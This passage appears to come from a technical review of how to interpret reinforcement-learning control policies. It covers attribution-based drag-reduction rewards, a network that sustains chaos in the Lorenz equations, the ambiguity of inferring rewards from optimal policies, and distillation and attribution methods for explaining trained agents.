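### Rewards built from attribution scores

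A network trained to reduce drag does not always learn the policy that reduces it most. In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to predict the flow a short time ahead. They then calculated attribution scores, which estimate how much each point in the flow contributes to the prediction's accuracy. They rewarded the control policy for lowering the total size of these scores, so the policy learned to weaken the regions that matter most for how the flow develops.

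This policy cut drag by 33.7% in the larger channel and 37.4% in the small training channel, compared with 31.9% and 36.5% for a policy trained directly on drag. The direct policy was therefore probably not optimal for its own reward, because an optimal policy would reduce long-run drag in the training channel at least as much as any other policy with the same inputs. Beneitez and colleagues suggest that the attribution reward guides training better when the network sees only part of the flow.

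Tonti and Vinuesa extended the idea in June 2026. They calculated attribution scores for predictions of wall friction, and for a combination of wall friction and wall pressure. Their table of results covers 50 new starting flows in the larger channel and gives costs and savings as percentages of the uncontrolled friction.

| Controller | Drag reduction | Cost of action | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
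| Opposition control | 23.0 | 0.15 | 22.9 |
| Trained on drag | 31.9 | 5.90 | 26.0 |
| Attribution, future velocity | 33.2 | 3.02 | 30.2 |
| Attribution, friction | 34.1 | 2.76 | 31.4 |
| Attribution, friction and pressure | 34.4 | 0.43 | 34.0 |

All four learned policies clearly reduce drag more than opposition control. The best two differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them given standard deviations of about 2 points across the starting flows. The difference in cost is much larger and more reliable.

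The joint distribution of wall action and wall pressure reveals more about these policies than the drag does. Almost all of the energy used for control goes into pushing fluid out against high pressure or drawing it in against low pressure. Three of the networks mostly blow and suck at their limits, over a wide range of pressures. The network that uses the least energy and opposition control both take small actions, mostly where the pressure is near its average. Their actions also change more slowly, staying correlated for about 5 and 4 viscous time units respectively, compared with 1 to 2 for the other networks. So the best network differs from opposition control in how much drag it removes, but acts in a similarly gentle, slow way.

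Tonti and Vinuesa call this "pressure-gated actuation", meaning that the policy acts when the pressure is small. But the policy observes only the two velocities, not the pressure. A simpler possibility is that strong blowing and suction themselves cause large pressure changes, so a policy with small actions would produce a narrow distribution without gating. Comparing each action with the pressure just before it would help distinguish the two explanations. Plotting the action against $u'$ and $v'$ would show whether the policy has also returned to following the vertical velocity.

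Opposition control can also outperform learned policies in a flow they were not trained on. Beneitez and colleagues applied their policies without retraining to a boundary layer, where the flow develops along a plate instead of repeating in a channel. The attribution policy cut drag by 32%, opposition control by about 15%, and the policy trained directly on drag by about 8%. The other two learned policies, one targeting streaks and the other the combined effect of sweeps and ejections, also did worse than opposition control. A learned policy's advantage over opposition control in one flow may therefore depend on features that another flow lacks.

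### Steering towards a generated flow

In *Policy-DRIFT*, Mahajan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a 48.95% drag reduction, the largest of the 2026 studies. They trained a generative model on recorded flows without control, under opposition control and under a learned policy. The model uses the current flow to generate a possible flow a short time ahead, and a second network steers the generated flow towards low drag and low effort. The control policy is rewarded for bringing the real flow close to the generated one. Once trained, the policy works without the generative model and uses only the two velocities at a height of 15.

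In the same tests, a network trained directly on drag reduced it by 42.13%, and opposition control reduced it by 35.23%. The paper's "16.2%" and "38.9%" improvements over these results are relative, and correspond to 6.8 and 13.7 percentage points. The tests covered six starting flows in the small channel, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, so the 6.8-point lead over the network trained on drag is uncertain unless it appeared in nearly all six. Other policies have lost a quarter or more of their drag reduction when moved from a small channel to a larger one, so the 48.95% is not comparable with the 34.4% from Tonti and Vinuesa's larger channel.

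The policy used about 37 times less energy than the network trained only on drag. Training with an ordinary reward that penalized action saved even more energy and cut drag by 42.86%. The generative model's specific contribution is therefore the further 6.1 points of drag reduction that the policy achieved.

Mahajan and colleagues, citing Bewley and colleagues, describe the result as close to a theoretical upper bound of just over 50%. But that figure is the drag reduction one method achieved, and the laminar flow at this Reynolds number has 73.9% less drag.

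To interpret the policy, they plotted the joint distribution of $u'$ and $v'$ at the measuring height under each controller. Sweeps and ejections are weakest under the new policy, and the vertical velocities stay small. These plots describe the flow that the policy produces, but different rules for blowing and suction could produce similar flows. Because the policy has only two inputs, plotting its action against them would show whether it opposes the vertical velocity, follows the streaks or combines the two. The policy might partly resemble opposition control, because a third of the generative model's training data came from flows under that rule.

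## A network that keeps a system chaotic

Sonoda and colleagues turned what they saw in their drag-reducing networks into hand-written rules and ran them. Vashishtha and Verma had already done this in 2019 for a much simpler system, the Lorenz equations. Their network keeps the system chaotic at a setting where chaos would otherwise die out. Motion is chaotic if it stays bounded without settling down or repeating, and if small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Chaos can be useful. For example, it mixes fluids well, and chaotic vibration spreads energy over many frequencies, which helps prevent resonance.

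### Chaos that dies out

The Lorenz equations are a simplified model of convection with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

With $\sigma = 10$, $\beta = 8/3$ and $\rho = 28$, the motion stays chaotic indefinitely. For $\rho$ between 13.93 and 24.06, it can be chaotic for a while and then settle. Vashishtha and Verma used $\rho = 20$, where the path eventually spirals into one of two fixed points, (7.12, 7.12, 19) or (-7.12, -7.12, 19). These points represent fluid rotating steadily in one direction or the other (Capeáns, Sabuco and colleagues, 2016, *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations*).

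The network observes $x$, $y$, $z$ and their rates of change, and has a memory. At each step of 0.02 time units, it can set each of the three parameters to within 10% of its original value, so $\rho$ stays between 18 and 22. No constant $\rho$ in this range sustains chaos, so to sustain it by changing $\rho$ alone, the network has to change $\rho$ at the right times.

The reward depends on the speed of the path,

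$$|V| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{dx}{dt}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{dy}{dt}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{dz}{dt}\right)^2},$$

which falls to zero at a fixed point. The network earns 10 for each step with a speed above 40 and loses 10 for any other step. It loses a further 100 at the end of an episode if its average reward over the last 2,000 steps is below -2. Training took 50 episodes of 4,000 steps, and the motion began to stay chaotic about halfway through.

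### Reading the policy

Vashishtha and Verma ran the trained network from 400 random starting points and coloured each point on the paths by the sign of the change in $\rho$. The change is mostly negative where $z$ is falling and mostly positive elsewhere. The changes in the other two parameters have a similar pattern.

The researchers judged this pattern from the plot and report no agreement statistic. An easy one to compute would be the share of steps in which the change in $\rho$ has the same sign as $dz/dt$. Because $dz/dt$ is an input to the network, it would also be easy to vary it and find where the network switches.

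### The sensitivity argument

Vashishtha and Verma explain the pattern by working out what a small change in $\rho$ does. The parameter appears only in the second equation, multiplied by $x$, so a change $\Delta\rho$ alters the rate of change of $y$ by

$$\Delta\left(\frac{dy}{dt}\right) = x\,\Delta\rho.$$

Suppose the path is circling the fixed point at (-7.12, -7.12, 19) and $z$ is falling. With $x$ near -7, lowering $\rho$ by 2 adds about 14 to the rate of change of $y$. As $y$ rises, the first equation makes $x$ rise too, and the path moves away from the fixed point towards the other side. Near the other fixed point, $x$ is positive, so lowering $\rho$ pushes $y$ and then $x$ down instead, which also moves the path away.

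Where $z$ is rising, the researchers argue that raising $\rho$ increases $y$, then $x$, then the speed of $z$. This wording fits only positive $x$. A second derivative covers both sides at once. Differentiating the third equation gives

$$\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} = y\,\frac{dx}{dt} + x\,\frac{dy}{dt} - \beta\,\frac{dz}{dt},$$

and since $\Delta\rho$ changes only $dy/dt$, it changes the right-hand side by $x^2\Delta\rho$. The square is never negative. Lowering $\rho$ while $z$ falls therefore makes it fall faster, and raising $\rho$ while $z$ rises makes it rise faster, whichever fixed point is nearby. It is like pushing a swing in the direction it is already moving.

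This gives the sign of a helpful action. Linearising the equations near a fixed point gives an estimate of its strength. Without control, the path circles the fixed point once every 0.72 time units, and the swing of $y$ (its largest distance from the fixed-point value) shrinks by 11% per turn. The table shows how much several ways of changing $\rho$ would add to the swing, not counting this shrinkage.

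| Rule | Change when $z$ rises | Change when $z$ falls | Added to swing per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's pattern at full strength | +2 | -2 | 5.6 |
| Lower only | 0 | -2 | 2.8 |
| Raise only | +2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Reversed pattern | -2 | +2 | -5.6 |
| Always raise | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Under the first three rules, small loops grow, so the path cannot settle at the fixed point. Always raising $\rho$ only slows the natural shrinkage to 6% per turn. The network's pattern differs from the timing that makes small loops grow fastest for only about 5% of each turn, so the pattern works very well near the fixed points.

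The estimate does not hold for large loops, and the fastest growth does not necessarily earn the most reward. A path earns no extra reward for exceeding a speed of 40, which corresponds to a swing of roughly 3 to 4. Finding the optimal action would require solving Bellman's equation for this reward, which no one did here.

Sensitivities over a longer period would be subject to the instability that limits adjoint simulations of turbulence. Pawar and Maulik (2020), in *Distributed deep reinforcement learning for simulation control*, attribute this instability to chaos. The argument above avoids this problem because it relies only on the immediate effect of a change.

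### Replacing the network with a rule

To test their explanation, Vashishtha and Verma ran the trained network with its changes to $\sigma$ and $\beta$ set to zero, and the motion stayed chaotic. They attribute this to the larger size of $\rho$, which allows larger changes. The sensitivities support this. Near a fixed point, the largest change in $\rho$ alters $dy/dt$ by about 14, while the largest change in $\beta$ alters $dz/dt$ by about 5. A change in $\sigma$ has no effect at the fixed point itself, because $\sigma$ multiplies $y - x$, which is zero there.

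They then replaced the network with a rule that lowers $\rho$ by 10% whenever $z$ is falling and otherwise does nothing. Starting from (10, 15, 35), the uncontrolled path spiralled into a fixed point, while the path under the rule remained chaotic. In a master's thesis on the same work, *Sustaining Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vashishtha (2020) calls the approach reverse-engineering.

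This is a stronger test than correlating actions, because the rule had to work without the network. The rule's success is also hard to explain as a side effect of changing the average $\rho$. According to *Transient chaos in the Lorenz equations* (2016), chaotic motion lasts exponentially longer as $\rho$ approaches 24.06, so a controller that raised $\rho$ at random times might also prolong the chaos. But the hand-written rule only lowers $\rho$, and holding $\rho$ at 18 permanently would make small loops shrink by 16% per turn instead of 11%.

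The rule therefore switches between two settings, 20 and 18, either of which would bring the system to rest if held constant. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (Pires, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reviews many systems in which alternating two orderly settings produces chaos. It also describes Danca's result that switching a parameter on a repeating schedule makes a system behave as if the parameter were fixed at its average. For this rule the average lies between 18 and 20, where chaos still dies out, so the rule's success probably depends on switching in response to $z$ rather than on a fixed schedule.

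A direct way to check this is to record the changes in $\rho$ from one run and replay them from another starting point. If the replayed changes also kept the Lorenz system chaotic, the sensitivity argument would be the wrong explanation. *Reinforcement-learning control of turbulence transition in the modified Hasegawa-Wakatani system* (2026) shows why this check is worthwhile. Its policy for controlling plasma turbulence had become "a near-open-loop schedule", meaning that its actions depended on the time and hardly at all on the state.

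### Actions that have no function

The hand-written rule omits the changes to $\sigma$ and $\beta$ and all increases in $\rho$. It still sustained chaos from the starting point shown, so those actions aren't necessary for that task. The reward provides little incentive to remove them during training, because it doesn't penalize parameter changes.

Correlation would not have revealed this. Suppose $z$ rises and falls for equal lengths of time, and a network raises $\rho$ by 2 when $z$ rises and lowers it by 2 when $z$ falls, while the rule outputs 0 and -2. The two sets of actions have a correlation of 1, although half of the network's actions are unnecessary. The slope is 2 and the concordance is 0.67, which would show that the actions differ, but not which of them the task requires.

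The increases in $\rho$ may be useful even though they are unnecessary. In the estimate above, they double the rate at which small loops grow, so they may shorten the time the path spends below the speed threshold and raise the reward. Vashishtha and Verma don't report the rewards of the reduced network or of the rule. If the increases made no difference to the reward either, one could say that they have no function for the objective the network was trained on.

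Removing one group of actions at a time can also mislead if different groups do the same job. According to the estimate, a rule that only raises $\rho$ has the same effect as one that only lowers it. If both rules worked in practice, neither half of the network's pattern would be necessary, but removing both might let the chaos die out. Similarly, running the network without its changes to $\sigma$ and $\beta$ shows that changing $\rho$ is enough, but not whether changing only $\sigma$ and $\beta$ would also work. Testing that would require switching off the changes to $\rho$ instead.

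### What a fuller test would measure

One path is weak evidence that the network keeps the system chaotic, because how long chaos lasts without control depends heavily on the starting point. *Numerical analysis of dynamical systems* (2018) reports that in the Lorenz equations at $\rho = 24$, chaos lasts about 18,000 time units from one starting point and more than 10 million from another. Uncontrolled chaos is much shorter-lived at $\rho = 20$, but a single long run could still come from a lucky starting point.

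*Metastable chaos in the ammonia ring laser* (Dykstra, Malos and colleagues, 1997) measured these durations in a laser that behaves much like the Lorenz equations, and in 100,000 simulations of the equations with other parameter values. Apart from a large excess of very short runs, the durations followed an exponential distribution, so chaotic motion has a roughly constant chance of ending per unit of time. A controller should reduce that chance as far as possible.

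For the Lorenz controllers, one could run the uncontrolled system, the network and the hand-written rule from the same several hundred starting points and compare how often each settles. If none of 400 runs settled within 80 time units, one could be 95% confident that the chance of settling was below about 1 in 10,700 per time unit. Vashishtha and Verma plotted 400 paths for the network but didn't report how many stayed chaotic, and they plotted only one for the rule. Pawar and Maulik trained three more networks with the same reward and design, and each sustained chaos in the one run shown for it, so the training result is repeatable. They didn't analyse the networks' policies or test the rule.

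The test should also measure chaos, because a path that repeats the same fast loop forever would earn the full reward without being chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby paths separate, is positive for chaotic motion and zero for a repeating loop. The sensitivity argument explains why the path leaves the fixed points but not where it goes afterwards, so it cannot replace this measurement.

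Finally, the test should report the whole distribution of rewards and durations, because an average can hide the difference between a controller that always works moderately well and one that usually works perfectly but sometimes lets the motion settle. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about noise, this distribution changes gradually with the starting point even when individual paths diverge exponentially.

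### Later comparisons with a derived law

Capeáns and colleagues had already derived a different controller for the Lorenz equations at $\rho = 20$. It moves the state directly at intervals instead of changing a parameter. Their program starts with a grid of points in the chaotic region. It repeatedly removes any point from which a disturbance could carry the path too far for a permitted control to bring it back to a remaining point. The points left at the end form a safe set, within which the controller can keep the path indefinitely. The control can even be smaller than the disturbance.

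A later version of the method computes a safety function $U(q)$, the smallest limit on the control that still guarantees confinement from state $q$. It satisfies

$$U(q) = \max_{\xi}\;\min_{q'}\;\max\big\{|q' - f(q,\xi)|,\;U(q')\big\},$$

where $f(q,\xi)$ is the next state after disturbance $\xi$, and $q'$ is the state to which the controller moves it. This resembles Bellman's equation, with the worst disturbance in place of the average and the largest control in place of the sum. The action that follows from it is therefore optimal for a stated objective, up to the accuracy of the grid and of the model.

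In *Controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz system with machine learning*, Valle, Capeans and colleagues (2025) compared this function with one predicted by a transformer with about 1.5 million weights. They reduced the Lorenz system to a one-dimensional map by recording $|y|$ whenever the path crossed $z = 20$, and gave the transformer 2,000 recorded points. They ran a controller based on each function for 100 crossings at two noise levels. Both controllers kept the motion chaotic, but the one based on the learned function used larger controls on average. The learned function's safe sets also left out some safe points and included some unsafe ones.

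The transformer's agreement with the reference is a different kind of evidence from the pattern that Vashishtha and Verma's Lorenz network found from rewards alone. In *AI-Driven Control of Chaos*, Valle, Capeans and colleagues (2024) trained the transformer on safety functions computed for random one-dimensional maps, so it learned to imitate the derived solution. Its performance on the Lorenz map shows that the imitation carries over to a new system.

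The more recent *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) also links its policies to an explicit law by design. It constructs a feedback law for a chaotic equation with eight actuators, then trains neural policies to stay near that law. The remaining differences between the policies and the law could show where training improved on it.

*Symmetry reduction for deep reinforcement learning active control of chaotic spatiotemporal dynamics* (Zeng and Graham, 2021) interprets a policy without deriving an action. Zeng and Graham trained a network to reduce the energy use of another chaotic equation and found that it steered the system to an equilibrium and held it there. They traced this equilibrium to a known equilibrium of the uncontrolled equation by gradually removing the forcing. Like Mahajan and colleagues' plots of the controlled flow, this analysis explains what the policy achieves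 but not how it chooses its actions.

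## What agreement shows about a policy whose workings are hidden

When a network's actions closely match a derived formula, saying that the network has learned the formula could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that the network acts like the formula in the states that researchers tested, that it would do so in other states too, or that it computes the formula internally.

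### From tested states to inner workings

For the tested states, the measures of agreement are the evidence, provided they include the slope and the residuals as well as the correlation. They imply very little about other states. In the room example, the optimal action was $-x$, and the five test rooms ranged from 2 degrees too cold to 2 degrees too warm. Consider a policy that outputs

$$a = -x + 0.1\,x\,(x^2-1)(x^2-4).$$

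The added term is zero in all five rooms, so every measure of agreement is perfect and the reward gap is zero. But in a room 3 degrees too warm, the policy heats it by another 9 degrees. A trained network is unlikely to learn this curve, but its behaviour can be just as wrong outside the range of its training states. To extend the claim to other states, one has to test them or have a reason to expect the same pattern there.

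Even perfect agreement in every state would not show how a network computes its actions. A digital thermometer has a limited number of readings, so a table with one entry per reading could match $-x$ everywhere without any arithmetic. Evidence about the computation has to come from inside the network, where one would look for the formula's intermediate quantities in the network's activity, change them, and check that the action changes as the formula predicts. Mikulik and colleagues took a step in this direction by translating a bandit network's memory into an optimal player's counts and finding that those counts predicted the network's behaviour well.

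A controller's inner computation hardly matters if the controller will only meet states like the tested ones. It matters more when nobody can test the relevant states in advance, because knowing the computation is then one of the few ways to predict what the network will do.

### Why a match does not identify the goal

A policy can match the optimal action for one reward although its training used another. In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which linear control laws are optimal for some quadratic cost, and found a condition that many of them satisfy. The one-dimensional case is short enough to work through. Let the state change according to

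$$\frac{dx}{dt} = fx + u,$$

where $f$ is the system's own tendency to drift away from the target and $u$ is the action. The controller uses the law $u = -kx$. The question is whether this law minimises the accumulated value of $qx^2 + u^2$ for some $q$ that is not negative.

Suppose that the lowest attainable future cost is $px^2$. Bellman's equation then says that the current cost plus the rate of change of the future cost,

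$$qx^2 + u^2 + 2px(fx+u),$$

is zero for the best action and positive for any other. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -px$, so $p$ must equal $k$. Substituting this back gives

$$q = k(k-2f).$$

Any law with a positive $k$ of at least $2f$ is therefore optimal for some cost of this kind. For example, the law $u = -3x$ is optimal for $q = 3$ if $f = 1$, for $q = 9$ if $f = 0$, and for $q = 15$ if $f = -1$. Someone who knows the law but not the system cannot tell how the cost weighs distance from the target against effort.

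Some sensible laws fail the condition. With $f = 1$, the law $u = -1.5x$ brings the system to rest, but the formula gives $q = -0.75$, which would reward distance from the target. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost can include the product of state and action, every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. For $u = -1.5x$, one such cost is $(x+u)^2 + x^2/4$. Being optimal for some quadratic cost therefore does little to distinguish one linear law from another.

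*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the ambiguity for any problem with finitely many states and actions. One source of it has been known since 1999: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and no action can change that term.

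The full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions is much larger. To construct one, choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state. Then give every optimal action an expected reward of exactly

$$\Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')],$$

and give every other action less than this expression, calculated for that action's own next states. With $\Psi = 0$ everywhere, optimal actions earn nothing and all others lose something. The reward $-(a-a^*)^2$, which pays only for copying the derived action, has this form. Wong and Campajola used a weighted version of it in one of their trading experiments. So a perfect match with the optimal trade fits a reward for profit after costs, and fits a reward for imitation equally well.

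The ambiguity grows further if we observe the policy only in the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states can then be almost anything, as long as it does not make entering them worthwhile.

The probabilities a policy outputs contain more information than its best action alone. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, an October 2026 paper about language models that operate software, studies training that penalises departures from the starting model. For an optimal policy under this penalty, the difference between two actions' log probabilities is proportional to the difference between their scores. Each score is the action's long-term value plus a term for how likely the starting model was to choose it. A high probability may therefore mean that the action is valuable, or only that the starting model was already likely to choose it.

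The ambiguity is less serious in the six cases than these results suggest, because the researchers wrote the rewards. They don't have to infer from the Lorenz network's actions, for example, that its training rewarded speed. Knowing only the form of the objective can also be enough to resolve the ambiguity. In the linear trading problem, the two coefficients of the optimal law, 0.418 and 0.611, determine the price of trading $\Gamma$ and the weight on risk $\lambda$.

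But that inference is fragile because the reward changes little near the optimum. An agent that makes 80% of every optimal trade loses only 1.2% of the reward. Yet its coefficients are exactly those of an optimal agent with $\Gamma = 1.70$ and $\lambda = 0.285$, although the true values are 1 and 0.3. Anyone who inferred the objective from this agent's trades would overestimate the cost of trading by 70%.

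Knowing the training reward also doesn't show what the network would do if circumstances changed. A network with fixed weights keeps following the same control law when the trading cost halves, unless the cost is one of its inputs. Inferring a reward from the policy would not solve this. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Raising the reward for reaching A by 10 and lowering the reward for reaching B by 10 leaves the expected reward, and so the optimal policy, unchanged. If the dynamics change so that the action always leads to A, the original and altered rewards for that action differ by 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected rewards can differ by any amount wherever the dynamics have changed, if rewards may depend on the next state.

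They also suggest that observing behaviour in several environments would narrow the possibilities. For the trading agents, one could train them with $\Gamma$ as an input and check whether the learned coefficients change with it as the derived ones do. A match across many values of $\Gamma$ would be much harder to explain by a different objective than a match at one.

### Dependence on the test states

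Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019), in *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, chose training inputs so that networks would have to learn known algorithms. They used three problems in which items arrive one at a time and every decision is final. Each problem already had a known short rule that is optimal or nearly so.

One problem is to assign advertising slots to advertisers with limited budgets. The classic rule, Balance, gives each slot to the interested advertiser with the largest share of its budget left. On some of the training inputs, no algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible revenue. But a random greedy algorithm also does quite well on these inputs, so a good score there would not show that a network had learned to balance. Kong and colleagues therefore added inputs on which greedy algorithms earn at most half of the possible revenue.

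One test of what the network had learned varied one advertiser's spending while holding all the others at half their budgets. The network had learned some form of balancing, but not the exact trade-off. Another version, which received only a coarse summary of the advertisers' spending, also balanced in general but failed when most advertisers had spent exactly half their budgets.

In the second problem, the network fills a knapsack of limited capacity with items of different sizes and values. The classic rule is to observe some early items, calculate a threshold for value per unit of size, and then accept only items above it. A network trained on one distribution of items learned to accept items above the right threshold. But its inputs did not include a record of earlier items, so it could not have calculated the threshold from them. It had learned a number that was correct for its training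 distribution.

A fixed threshold and a calculated one would have looked the same on the original distribution alone, but a mixture of two kinds of input revealed the difference. All items had the same value, but their sizes were, for example, 1 or 4 in one kind and 4 or 16 in the other, so each kind needed its own threshold. The network used a single threshold and achieved 73% of the optimum. When Kong and colleagues added a histogram of the value-to-size ratios seen so far, a network used the right threshold for each kind and achieved 95%.

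In the third problem, the network has to pick the largest of a sequence of numbers. When the numbers always came from the same distribution, it learned to accept any number above a threshold that falls over time, which is optimal in that case. When the distribution changed from one sequence to the next, it learned to skip about the first 37% of the numbers and then take the next one larger than all of those, which is the classic rule for unknown distributions. Because the training inputs determined which algorithm the network learned, they also determine which rule its actions should be compared with.

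Testing on new tasks isn't always enough either. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks for which the optimal policy can be computed exactly. Training reduced the squared difference between the model's action scores and the optimal ones by 69 to 90%, and the reduction was as large on held-out tasks as on the training tasks. The researchers then changed only how the program presented each state to the model. The actions, their effects and the rewards stayed the same, so the optimal decisions didn't change.

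| Change in presentation | States where the model's top choice changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.0% |
| Menu of actions as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Permuted action codes | 25.3% | 67.6% |
| Shifted action codes | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Reversed action codes | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Reversed order of information | 52.0% | 19.2% |

The agreement carried over to new tasks but not to a new layout. The table also shows that the number of disagreements does not fully predict how much they hurt performance. Reversing the action codes changed more of the model's choices than shifting them did, but the model succeeded more often with the reversed codes.

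The symmetries of the equations allow similar tests in the six cases, which have no layouts to rearrange. Reversing the signs of both the signal and the position should reverse the optimal trade. Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ in the Lorenz equations should not affect the best change in $\rho$. These tests work even when the optimal action is unknown. On the quartic hill, for instance, mirroring the quantum particle's state should reverse the force.

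### Correlation through a common cause

An action can correlate with a quantity that the policy does not use when both depend on a third quantity. Suppose two thermometers in a room each show the true temperature plus an independent error, and the variance of each error is a quarter of the variance of the temperature. The correlation between the two readings is $1/1.25$, or 0.8. If a network outputs minus the first reading, its actions have a correlation of 0.8 with a reference action based on the second, even though the network never receives the second reading. The best correlations that von Bassewitz and colleagues reported are about this high.

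An action can also depend strongly on a variable but correlate only weakly with it. The linear trading law sells 0.418 units for every unit of position, but the position follows the signal, and the law's two terms largely cancel. In the states that the law itself produces, the trade has a correlation of only -0.12 with the position, compared with 0.41 with the signal. Someone who looked only at these correlations might conclude that the trader ignores its position.

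Intervening on the inputs, by changing one while holding the others fixed, separates these possibilities. In the thermometer example, changing the second reading has no effect. In the trading example, adding one unit to the position lowers the trade by 0.418, however the inputs are correlated in ordinary use. Regressing the action on all the inputs can give the same answer, but only if the inputs vary independently enough in the recorded data.

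A derived action is especially useful here because it predicts the size of each response. A network that reacted to position by -0.2 instead of -0.418 would be using the right input too weakly. Its predictions of no response are just as informative, as the reordered web tasks showed.

Some interventions produce inputs that could never occur. The Lorenz network receives $x$, $y$, $z$ and their rates of change, but $x$, $y$ and $z$ already determine $dz/dt$. If only the $dz/dt$ input were changed and the network didn't respond, it might still be computing whether $z$ is rising from the other inputs. A safer test keeps $z$ at 19, changes $x$ and $y$ so that $dz/dt$ changes sign, and updates all the rates to match. This checks whether the network responds to the motion of $z$ rather than to one particular input, though the changes in $x$ and $y$ could also affect the action directly. Repeating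 the test at several values of $z$ would help to separate the two effects.

### When nobody can derive a reference

For most networks, nobody can derive an optimal action to compare with the policy's. One alternative is to calculate attribution scores for the policy's inputs, commonly Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected action when that input is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time.

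Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, calculated Shapley values for networks that play the video games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner and land a simulated spacecraft. This method requires no equations for the game and can show which inputs matter in a policy that nobody understands, but it does not show whether the action was good. In an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that the values explain particular states but not the agent's overall behaviour. There is a further limit in Ms. Pac-Man, where the inputs are 16 features that a network extracts from the screen, and a high value for a feature does not show what that feature represents.

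Attribution can also credit an input that has no influence on the policy but shares a cause with one that does. *ReShap* fills in unrevealed inputs by averaging over states that match the revealed ones. Suppose a policy receives readings from two thermometers but outputs the first and ignores the second, and both readings are one unit above average. Revealing the second reading first raises the expected output by 0.8, because the readings are correlated, while revealing it last changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the ignored thermometer a credit of 0.4 and the other 0.6, whereas an intervention would give the ignored one zero.

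Distillation instead fits a surrogate, a small, readable imitation of the network. Qian and colleagues tried decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression. In Road Runner, the trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% as much reward as two of the original networks. A third network always chose the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly, and that match is no evidence of how well the method works.

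In the spacecraft task, imitating a policy closely did not mean earning a similar reward. For one network, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's reward, while logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure, which makes sense for someone who wants to use the small policy. But a model that earns twice the network's reward clearly doesn't reproduce some of the network's mistakes, which matters when the goal is to interpret the network.

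A distilled policy covers every state, can run in place of the network, and may be simple enough for formal proofs. Saulières describes VIPER, a method that extracts decision trees so that software can check, for example, that a balancing pole never falls below a certain height. The proof applies to the tree, so engineers would benefit from the proof only if they used the tree as the controller.

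It can be hard to say how readable a small policy is. Researchers call a policy simulatable if a person can work out its actions by hand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measured this without human participants by writing about 40,000 distilled policies as plain programs and recording how long each took to compute an action and how many bytes it occupied. Decision trees were more readable than neural networks when judged by computing time. When judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because computing one action uses only one branch of a tree, but reading the whole policy means reading every branch.

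One of their programs controls a car that has to rock back and forth to escape from a valley. It computes a score for each of three actions, as a weighted sum of position and velocity plus a constant, and takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, this means that it pushes left when the velocity is below about -0.009, coasts when the velocity is close to the speed limit of 0.07, and otherwise pushes right. So it pushes the car roughly in the direction it is already moving, as the Lorenz network does with $z$. This rule is easy to derive from the program, but explaining why it works still requires the physics of the valley.

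In tests by Kohler and colleagues, some relatively simple policies solved the game Pong, which has 20 input variables in the version they used, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Qian and colleagues tested whether people could read a decision tree by asking 50 participants to work out which action it would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. Their answers could all have been correct even if the tree misrepresented the network.

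A derived optimal action can also be hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues chose problems whose best algorithms are short, and excluded those whose solutions exist only as the output of a long computation. The trading law fits on one line, but an exact solution of the 20-pull bandit game is a table with thousands of entries. If a network's actions matched that table, that would be good evidence that the network plays well, but reading the table would not explain much about the strategy.

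Where both kinds of method are available, one can distill the residual by subtracting the derived action from the network's action and fitting a small decision tree to the difference. The tree would describe only the part of the network's action that the derivation doesn't explain. If the tree for the quartic hill split mainly on the quantum particle's spread, which the linear law ignores, one could derive a new reference that includes the spread and test the network against it.
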